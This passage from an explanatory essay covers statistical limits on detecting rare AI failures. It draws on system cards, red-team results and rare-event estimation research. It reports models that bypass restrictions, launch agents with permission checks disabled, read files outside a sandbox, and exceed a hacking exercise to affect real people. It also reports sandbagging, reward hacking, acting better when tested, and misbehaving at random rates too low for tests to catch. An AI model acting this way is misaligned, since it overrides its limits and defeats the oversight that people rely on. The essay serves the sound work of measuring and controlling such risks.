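times as many tests. The ratio is 1 if all failures are equally bad and 2 if severity follows an exponential distribution. In the example it is 98. For a power-law tail with an index of 2 or less it is infinite, so no number of tests gives the usual kind of accuracy.

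If no failure can do more than M units of harm, n tests without a failure support an upper bound of 3M/n on expected harm per use. With M = 10,000, even 30,000 such tests support a bound of only about 1 unit per use.

The same calculation applies when banks backtest VaR over a year of 250 trading days. A loss that occurs once in 2,500 days has a 9.5% chance of appearing in that year, the same chance as seeing a failure in 1,000 tests of a system that fails once in 10,000 cases, because nr is 0.1 in both. Ten years of data raise the chance to 63%, but markets and the bank's positions change, so the older losses may be a poor guide to the current portfolio. Repeating the backtest every day hardly helps, since two consecutive tests share 249 of their 250 days.

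Even 9.5% is too high if bad days cluster, as they tend to in financial markets. If these losses come in runs of five days, a run starts only once in 12,500 days, and a given year has about a 2% chance of containing any such loss.

### Published rates of rare misbehaviour

AI companies report test results in system cards, which describe a new model and its risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives the number of trials for several rare kinds of misbehaviour. Two of its tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Two others concern sandbagging, which is deliberately poor work on a test of dangerous abilities.

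The limits in the table are 95% confidence limits calculated from the published counts. The last column treats each scenario as one test, which a model fails if any attack in that scenario succeeds.

| Test | Failures | Limit per attempt | Limit per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, computer use | 2 of 2,800 attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.22% | 39% |
| Prompt injection, browser with full safeguards | 0 of 1,100 attempts, in 0 of 110 scenarios | 0.27% | 2.7% |
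| Sandbagging, biology and chemistry | 0 of 500 transcripts | 0.6% | – |
| Sandbagging, cybersecurity | 0 of 300 transcripts | 1.0% | – |

The two limits for computer use differ so much because the attacker made 200 attempts at each of only 14 scenarios. The limit per attempt is valid for new situations only if the attempts are independent, and the results for another model, Claude Opus 5, suggest that they aren't. All five successful attacks on it came in the same scenario, which would happen about once in 38,000 times if each success were equally likely to fall in any of the 14.

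The attempts therefore show how often this attacker succeeds in these scenarios. The better sample size for judging how the model would do in new scenarios is the 14 scenarios tested, and two failures out of 14 are compatible with an attacker eventually breaking more than a third of similar scenarios. That may overstate the risk from real attacks, because Gray Swan's attacker trained on the test scenarios, and a real attacker usually doesn't know the target so well or get 200 attempts unnoticed.

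We also can't rank the two models from these counts, because, as Anthropic notes, two successes and five are indistinguishable at such low rates. If the observed rates were the true ones, we would need about 17,000 independent attempts on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 found the model working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, and launching other agents with permission checks turned off in less than 0.001%. Anthropic does not give the number of completions, so readers cannot put a confidence limit on these rates. Supporting a rate below 0.001% would take 300,000 completions with no cases, and more if there were any.

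Monitoring also counts only the failures that a person or program recognises. If a monitor recognises a share d of failures, the chance of finding one is 1 − (1 − dr)^n, so a monitor that recognises half of them needs about twice as many cases for the same chance as one that recognises them all. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed test environment, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its records and found that the older Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation, which had gone unnoticed.

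Anthropic's broadest test is an automated audit, in which another model probes the new one in about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, a behaviour that occurs in 1 scenario in 10,000 has a 19% chance of appearing at least once. Anthropic accepts as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations.

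### Inputs unlike those of deployment

The audit's scenarios also deliberately overrepresent situations that seem dangerous or revealing. This makes failures easier to find, but it makes their rate in real use harder to estimate.

A developer can correct the limit if they know how much the test inputs differ from real ones. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in deployment as in the tests, the failure rate in deployment is at most w times the rate in the tests, and n tests without a failure support a limit of 3w/n. Suppose 2% of the test cases but 40% of real requests are in languages other than English. Then w is 20, and 30,000 tests without a failure support a rate below 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's audit sessions are also mostly in English. If the tests leave out a kind of input that occurs in deployment, w is infinite and the tests give no limit.

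A failure can be common in a setting that earlier tests hardly cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This result is compatible with a failure rate of about 11% to 35% in that setting, so 43 runs were enough to reveal the problem. Anthropic's internal evaluations had not caught it. If such settings made up 1 in 10,000 of a developer's tests, a failure at the observed rate of 21% would appear about once in 48,000 tests.

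### Models that recognise a test

All these limits also assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Recent models often consider that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases when the institute tested it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

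In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in deployment. If it considers this in 96% of 30,000 tests, only the other 1,200 provide any information, and seeing no failures would support a failure rate below 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it considers this in every test, running more tests would not help.

However, a model can consider that it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would. Measuring the size of the effect requires experiments that change whether the model believes it is in a test, or that compare tests with real use. So far, their results differ even on the direction of the effect.

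In an experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one model behaved better when told it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. If a model failed five times as often in use as in tests, the upper limit on its failure rate in use after n clean tests would be about 15/n instead of 3/n. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and its author calls the findings very tentative.

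OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although they mentioned far more often there that they were being evaluated. Their behaviour depended on what they thought the test was measuring. They respected the warning in 61% of runs where they guessed correctly, but in only 23% of runs where they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions.

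The study matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them even though it misjudged the rate. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct that error, because it would reduce only random error.

System cards now measure test awareness more carefully than its effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The card gives almost no estimate of whether that awareness made those choices better or worse. AISI found that two earlier Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but said that it could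 not rule out an effect of test awareness and had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

A model could also escape detection without recognising tests, by misbehaving at random with a very low probability. An action that it takes once in a million cases has a 3% chance of appearing in 30,000 tests but would occur about 100 times in 100 million uses. To check whether Mythos 5.1 can do this, Anthropic asked it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the model had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples, where a 1% rate would have produced about 40. When the prompt supplied a random string, it took the action, but less than 1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't find the low rate reassuring in itself, because a model that acts more rarely than it intends is harder to catch with a test of fixed size.

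## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A thousand tests without a failure are too few to estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in a million cases. By the rule of three, they show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Researchers have tried to learn more from the same number of tests by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, by making failures artificially common, and by modelling what happens inside the network.

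### A line through the ten worst prompts

A prompt that gets a safe response today may have a small probability of getting a bad one tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that probability, r, for every prompt in the evaluation set. If the bad response is one fixed sentence, the model's own word-by-word probabilities give r directly, however small it is, and nobody has to wait for the sentence to appear. They turn r into a score,

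s = −log(−log r),

which rises with r. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts scoring above s falls in a simple way once s is large:

log P(score > s) ≈ a × s + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives Q(n), the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and the probability that goes with it:

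Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a and r = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign on b. The worst of n prompts scores above Q(n) about 63% of the time.

For example, suppose that, according to the line fitted to 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an r above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has an r above 10^−4. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log r by two thirds.

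| Number of prompts, n | Value of r that one prompt in n exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. But if the line holds up to 100,000 prompts, a deployment of that size has about a 12% chance of producing at least one bad response.

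Small errors in the line change the forecast a lot at this distance. If the line gave a one-in-1,000 value of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the line with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

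| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest r among the deployment prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with r above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The normal curve does badly because ordinary prompts determine its shape, and they reveal little about the worst ones.

For the highest r, the line came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. When it extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the misses must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the misses concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

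Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses responses that give the same dangerous information in other words. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. For substances where no evaluation prompt had succeeded more than half the time, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether a deployment prompt would. But sampling takes far more computation, and 500 responses per prompt are too few to measure an r much below 1 in 500, so the forecasts can't use the smallest values of r.

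They also tested harmless-looking system prompts, which are instructions that set up a model as, for example, a health assistant. They forecast how likely the worst of these prompts was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts using the normal curve.

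This is fairly strong evidence that the line works when deployment prompts come from the same source as the evaluation prompts. But the tests extend to at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, and real deployments can be many orders of magnitude larger than that.

### Making failures common and reweighting them

Importance sampling produces failures on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of a case x in ordinary use and g(x) its probability under a sampler that favours failures. Then

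P(failure) = E_g[ f(x) / g(x) × 1{x fails} ],

where E_g is the average over cases drawn from the sampler. Each failure counts for less the more the sampler favours it.

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the sampler produces failures half the time, raising the probability of each by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of two in a million. A tester who draws 1,000 cases will see about 500 failures and estimate the rate to within about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion cases for the same precision.

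The estimate can be badly wrong when the system can fail in a way the sampler rarely produces. Suppose a second kind of failure is nine times as common as the first in ordinary use but appears only once in a million draws from the sampler. The true failure rate is now ten in a million. In 99.9% of runs with 1,000 draws, the tester never sees the second kind and still reports one in a million, with the same apparent precision of 3%. In most of the other runs, the second kind appears once with a weight of 9, and the estimate rises to 0.9%. The estimator is correct on average, but nearly every estimate is wrong by a factor of ten or more. The average is also wrong if the sampler can't produce the second kind at all.

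Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. It is hard to avoid in language models because the weight of a response is a product of one ratio per word, so small mismatches multiply over a long text. Training a sampler to produce more failures can worsen under-coverage by concentrating the sampler on the few kinds of failure that are easiest to find. Schwarzer and Niekum add that building a good sampler requires much of the knowledge the test is supposed to provide, and that producing many failures may be unacceptable if each one does real damage.

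### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Importance sampling has to find failures to estimate how often they occur. The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, has looked for methods that don't need to find any. Its motivating example is a model that applies SHA-256, a standard hash function that scrambles any text into 256 bits, to its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate the probability that a random input will produce it. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2^−256.

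Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this idea to a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from an input. They split the final activations for each of n random inputs into two uncorrelated parts. Treating the two parts as independent, they paired every first part with every second part and counted how many of the n² combinations would produce the rare output.

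Suppose an output is bad only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is unusually high for one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, one input in a million produces a bad output. A sample of 1,000 inputs will probably contain no bad output, but it will typically contain about one high value of each part. Pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives a million combinations, about one of which has both parts high, so the method correctly estimates a rate of one in a million. But if both parts are high for exactly the same inputs, the true rate is one in 1,000, and the method underestimates it by a factor of 1,000. Uncorrelated parts are more likely to be independent, but they aren't always.

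Wu and Hilton compared this method with importance sampling on three small language models. The inputs were random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens that the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and established the true rates by running the model on over four billion inputs. They allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

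They scored each estimate by x − log x − 1, where x is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table gives average scores.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the model's outputs | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
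| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat the activation methods. Recombining activations helped less in the deeper models, and using many more samples improved the estimates only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption limited the method. The random walk changes one token at a time and accounts for how tokens interact, which may be why it did best on the deepest model.

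However, Wu and Hilton scored the methods only after adjusting their estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that testers don't know those probabilities in practice. They reran the benchmark without the adjustment, using a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so returned exactly zero, while recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high.

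They also introduced a splitting method, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each succeed one time in ten. The method starts from a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat every earlier method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the 2-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates the risk.

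The splitting method draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs, and some of its worst underestimates occurred where the real activations had a heavier tail than the fitted distribution. Activation methods can work without a failing input, but they still need ordinary activations to be informative about rare ones. Parulekar and Liu also describe 2026 work by Wu and others that estimates such probabilities without sampling, so far for networks with random weights rather than trained ones.

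### Rare responses to one prompt

Wu and Hilton's models always give the same output for the same input, so all the randomness is in the inputs. Most of the work in 2026 instead fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model gives a rare response by chance.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces something very hard to read. To favour difficult stories, they multiplied each story's probability by an exponential function of its reading difficulty. Nobody can sample from the resulting distribution directly, so they started with a story, cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change by a rule that produces the right distribution in the long run. They did this with several strengths of bias, then combined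 and reweighted the samples.

With about 400 million tokens for each approach, this method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates deep in the tail by nearly their own size, so Dorman and colleagues trust the deep-tail estimates only to the right order of magnitude. The hardest texts were often long repetitions of a single syllable. The model assigned these continuations fairly high probability, although they looked nothing like the stories it was trained on.

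Changing one ending at a time makes it hard to reach a kind of response that is very different from all the others. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events whose probabilities they had verified independently, it found none of the events rarer than about one in 100,000. Their own approach changes the model's weights until the rare response becomes common, then samples from the altered model. To limit under-coverage, it penalises the altered model for departing too far from the original, and adjusts the penalty according to how uneven the importance weights become.

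They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, in which particular tokens appear in the text, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in ten million, even counting the training of the sampler. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over the events in that range, which is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

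In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw only from the original model and regularly move the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives on safety-related tasks, for both small and large models.

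These methods could supply the values of r that Jones and colleagues need, with far less computation than sampling hundreds of responses to every prompt. But they start from a given prompt, so they can't find rare kinds of prompt on which the model nearly always fails.

### Why the line usually predicts too much

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the line's errors come from by splitting the difference between the forecast and the actual highest score in deployment into parts.

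One part is an upward bias that remains even if the true tail is straight. Suppose scores have an exponential tail with mean 1. When the number of prompts grows a hundredfold, the highest score rises by 4.6 on average, but the forecast rises by 6.1. For a thousandfold increase, the figures are 6.9 and 9.2. The method fits a line for rarity as a function of score, then inverts it to forecast the score at a given rarity. Random scatter in the ten scores flattens the line, so it reaches a given rarity at a higher score.

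Suppose the true tail in the earlier example follows the line exactly. An average forecast from 1,000 prompts would then put r for the worst of 100,000 at about 5.9%, when it is really about 2.5%. (Both figures are average scores converted back into probabilities.) This overestimate agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low only 34% of the time.

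The shape of the tail can add to this bias or offset it. If the tail thins out faster than an exponential, the line overshoots further. With a tail heavier than an exponential, the line may fall short. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on real chatbot conversations, forecasting from 5,000 cases to 50,000. Their forecasts were too high on average for reply length and toxicity, which have upper limits that a straight line doesn't account for. They were too low for the total improbability of the text.

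### Why it misses a hidden failure mode

The dangerous error arises when a rare failure mode is missing from the evaluation set and present in deployment. If a share ε of prompts belongs to that mode, the probability of this happening with m evaluation prompts and n deployment prompts is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

The table uses 1,000 evaluation prompts and 100,000 deployment prompts.

| Share of prompts in the rare mode | Chance that only deployment contains it |
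|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% |

Suppose that in the worked example, one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a kind that gets a bad response 90% of the time. Deployment will contain about ten such prompts, and about nine of them will get bad responses. The line fitted without them predicts 0.13, and its upward bias is far too small to make up for leaving them out.

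Adjusting the forecast for past errors doesn't help much either, because two models can have identical scores on ordinary prompts, and therefore identical forecasts, while only one of them has the hidden mode. Any correction based on the forecast alone would be the same for both.

Risk shifting would produce this shape, because a seller who minimises VaR ends up with a gap between the ordinary losses and the large one, as does Basak and Shapiro's investor. The line relies on cases worsening gradually from the ordinary losses to the large one, which doesn't happen here.

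Optimisation against an evaluation set also tends to leave the failures that the line misses. With 1,000 prompts, a developer will probably find and remove a failure mode that occurs in 1 in 100 cases, but will usually overlook one that occurs in 1 in 10,000. The table shows that the line is most likely to be wrong in this situation. Choosing among candidate models can have the same effect without changing any of them, as when 300 tests screened out the candidates with common, mild failures and left those with rare, grave ones.

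Further training can lower the forecast while the danger stays the same. Suppose it doubles −log r for ordinary prompts, so that an r of 10^−4 becomes 10^−8, but leaves the rare kind at 90%. The forecast for 100,000 prompts then falls from 1.7% to 0.03%. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that ordinary fine-tuning can widen the gap between forecast and actual risk even as average risk falls, so they train models on the forecast error itself.

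A forecast that turns out too low doesn't prove that optimisation shifted the risk, because the rare failure mode may have been there from the start. A developer would have to test the same kind of prompt before and after training to tell the difference. The forecast accuracy Jones and colleagues report doesn't show whether optimisation shifts risk, because they drew both sets of prompts from the same source and did not train or select the models against the evaluation prompts before checking the forecasts.

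## Training against the tests and the tail forecasts

If a tail forecast is inaccurate, a developer can try to improve the forecasting method or train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a revised version of the paper discussed above, trains the model, using the forecast error as the loss. In early runs, this sometimes improved the forecast by making the model more dangerous. Other researchers have trained models to behave well on safety tests and then looked for the same failures under conditions the tests leave out.

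### Accurate forecasts of a more dangerous model

Schwarzer and Niekum divide each training set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the ten highest evaluation scores and compare it with the highest deployment scores. If s_j is the j-th highest deployment score and f_j is the line's forecast of it, the loss is

L = Σ w_j × (f_j − s_j)²,

where the sum covers the deployment scores that are too rare for the evaluation set to represent. The weights w_j make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally.

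This loss falls whenever f_j and s_j move closer together, whichever of them moves. In the previous section's example, the line predicted a probability of 0.13, but a rare kind of prompt got a bad response with probability 0.9. Training could make the forecast accurate by lowering the rare prompts' probability to 0.13, or by making ordinary prompts so much riskier that the line predicts 0.9.

The main experiment uses Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 600 million parameters. Its system prompt contains a one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it. Each user prompt is an attempt to extract the password, and r is the probability that the reply starts with the password. Every password has 935 test prompts, including three that an algorithm optimised to make this model leak it. About 87% of the time, a random evaluation set of 44 prompts includes none of these three, so all three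 are in the deployment set.

Schwarzer and Niekum trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others. The table compares three versions of the method. The forecast error is the squared error in orders of magnitude. The probabilities are geometric means over several runs.

| Version | Forecast error, before → after | Leak probability of the riskiest prompt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, all changes allowed | 2.9 → 0.33 | 11% → 55% |
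| Fixed split, increases in risk blocked | 2.9 → 6.4 | 10% → 3 × 10^−12 |
| New split at every step, increases in risk blocked | 3.1 → 0.07 | 7% → 2.5 × 10^−41 |

In the first row, the forecast improved greatly while the riskiest prompt became five times as likely to reveal the password. The training loss penalised departures from the original model, but this didn't prevent the increase.

### Why new splits and a block on risk help

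A fixed split lets training tailor the model to particular prompts. When each prompt stayed on the same side of the split, training raised the scores of the evaluation prompts and left those of the deployment prompts unchanged. The line then matched those deployment prompts, but the loss was orders of magnitude higher on new sets of prompts.

If the prompts are split randomly again at every step, a given prompt is in the evaluation set about once in 21 steps and in the deployment set otherwise. Raising its score may lift the line when it is in the evaluation set, but makes the deployment scores harder to match in the other steps. On average, only changes that improve the forecast for any split are worth making.

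To block increases in risk, Schwarzer and Niekum discard the part of the gradient that would raise a prompt's score. A deployment score can affect training only when the forecast is below it, because only then does lowering the score reduce the error. Whether an evaluation score can affect training depends on how lowering it moves the line. If the forecast is too low, lowering the smaller scores among the ten can still reduce the error by making the line steeper.

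The block works best when the evaluation set lacks the rare kind of prompt. The forecast is then too low, and the easiest remaining way to make it accurate is to make the rare prompts safer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on random splits with a rare prompt in the deployment set. The riskiest rare deployment prompt could influence training 98% of the time when the ten highest evaluation scores included no rare prompt, but only 3.5% of the time when they included one.

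However, the block applies to each score separately, and all the scores depend on the same network. An update that lowers one score can still raise another, so the developer has to measure the risk after training. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the new splits, because the version in the last row trained for four times as many steps and tracked more prompts.

### Results in the password game and the gridworld

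In the password game, the full method reduced the forecast error about 60-fold on average over ten runs, with a median of 46-fold. The typical forecast went from being off by a factor of about 57 to less than 2.

Training the model directly to lower the leak probabilities made the riskiest prompt about as safe as the new method did, but reduced the forecast error less than sixfold. Correcting the original model's forecasts without changing the model also reduced the error less than sixfold. The new method therefore mainly improved predictability. Its models also answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while the directly trained models answered between none and nine.

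Part of the improvement may come from squeezing the scores together, because a line fitted to tightly packed scores can only have small errors. In a harder version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained scores to roughly their original spread, and the forecast error was then about five times larger than before training. The tail had become lower and narrower, but not straighter. They still treat the gain from squeezing as valid because the forecasts are more accurate.

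They also tried a gentler method that keeps the scores near their original levels and spread. It reduced the error 4.4-fold in the harder game and 3.2-fold on real user prompts that a dataset had labelled toxic. For these prompts, the bad outcome was a reply that began with an offensive word. Before training, the forecasts for all eleven models were too low. The gentler method barely changed the models, but every test set of toxic prompts contained at least one prompt that became riskier, by up to a factor of ten.

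In the second main experiment, an agent has to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid within ten steps. About one layout in 650 is full of traps, and the others have none. The agent's loss is its regret, the difference between the best possible return and its own. An evaluation set of 96 layouts usually contains none with traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three.

| Measure | Trained on the forecast error | Trained to maximise return |
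|---|---|---|
| Reduction in forecast error | 14-fold | 15-fold |
| Same, after also correcting the forecasts | 52-fold | 26-fold |
| Worst regret, compared with before | 1/3.5 | 1/2.6 |
| Increase in average return | 27% | 18% |

Ordinary training did just as well on forecast error here until Schwarzer and Niekum corrected each method's forecasts for past errors. So predictability and good performance don't have to conflict, at least in a small grid where the agent can still improve at everything.

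The method's main limitation is that a developer needs a deployment-sized set of scores during training. That set has to include the rare prompts, or training can't make the model's responses to them safer. Training still cut the error 59-fold when the evaluation sets contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment sets only the other kinds, but it had samples of both. In both main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum built the rare failure modes themselves and trained models of at most eight billion parameters. They tested new passwords and layouts, but no new kinds of prompt.

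Training against a score can also move a failure to a place the score doesn't cover. Here the score covers only the first word of a reply, so a trained model might leak the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it appeared only after the first word. Neither the model trained on the forecast error nor the one trained directly on risk leaked it in any reply, so there is no sign that the failure moved.

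### Failures that return with a cue

Training has moved a failure if the failure happens more often under untested conditions with the training than without it. If the rate under those conditions is the same, or lower but still above zero, some of the failure remains. A remaining failure becomes hidden if the tests revealed it before the training but no longer do.

Experiments on emergent misalignment allow a rough version of this comparison. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that further fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress this.

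In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested that remedy and two others more widely. They asked models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, then asked them again with a cue from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template.

One remedy is to mix ordinary chat data into the training set, and another is to train the model on chat data afterwards. A third, called inoculation prompting, adds a line to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on examples that lead a model to adopt the persona of Hitler, and measured how often the model gave his name as its own.

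| Remedy | Without the cue: no remedy → remedy | With the cue: no remedy → remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mix in 10% chat data (GPT-4o) | 20% → under 0.4% | 65% → 25% |
| Train on 10,000 chats afterwards (GPT-4o) | 20% → 0.1% or less | 65% → 0.41% |
| Inoculation prompt (GPT-4.1) | 31% → 1% or less in 7 of 10 models | no clear pattern → nearly 100% |

The rates of 20% and 65% come from an earlier study of models trained on insecure code alone, so the comparison in the first two rows is only approximate.

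Mixing in chat data left much of the failure in place and made it harder to detect. The failure rate with the cue fell by more than half, but the cue had tripled the failure rate before the change and multiplied it by more than 60 afterwards, so a clean result on ordinary questions is now much less reassuring. If one request in 1,000 contained such a cue, the model would fail on 0.025% of requests, and 1,000 random tests would have only a 22% chance of showing a failure.

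Training on chats afterwards worked far better and removed most of the failure. The failure remained in 0.41% of answers, or about ten out of 2,400, and most of those came from two of the eight questions.

Inoculation is the clearest case of a failure moving to other prompts. With the inoculation line in the prompt, the models almost always claimed to be Hitler, far above the original 31%. This isn't very surprising, because the training data had paired that line with the persona. More worryingly, some models also adopted the persona when given the opposite instruction, never to play an unexpected character, which test writers would be unlikely to think of trying.

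The effect was much weaker for bad behaviour in general. Inoculation reduced the rate from 11% to 6% without the line, but the rate was 13% with it. A different inoculation line brought the persona back only when the test prompt closely resembled that line. How far a failure moves therefore depends on details that a developer may not be able to predict.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general behaviour and teaches it what to do in particular contexts. The remedies mostly reverse the general shift. How well a network can separate ordinary cases from rare ones matters for risk shifting, and in these experiments a fixed phrase or a code template was enough to make a model behave well in one context and badly in another.

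Their models learned from small sets of example answers, but developers also use reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic that comes closer to normal practice. Its models had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and behaved badly in other ways too. Safety training on chats then removed the bad behaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The rate on those tests didn't rise, so the training hadn't moved the bad behaviour there, but a developer who ran only the chat tests would have missed what remained.

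### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic trained against one of its own safety tests. The test gives a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model behaved well.

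| Added training data | Size in tokens | Bad actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
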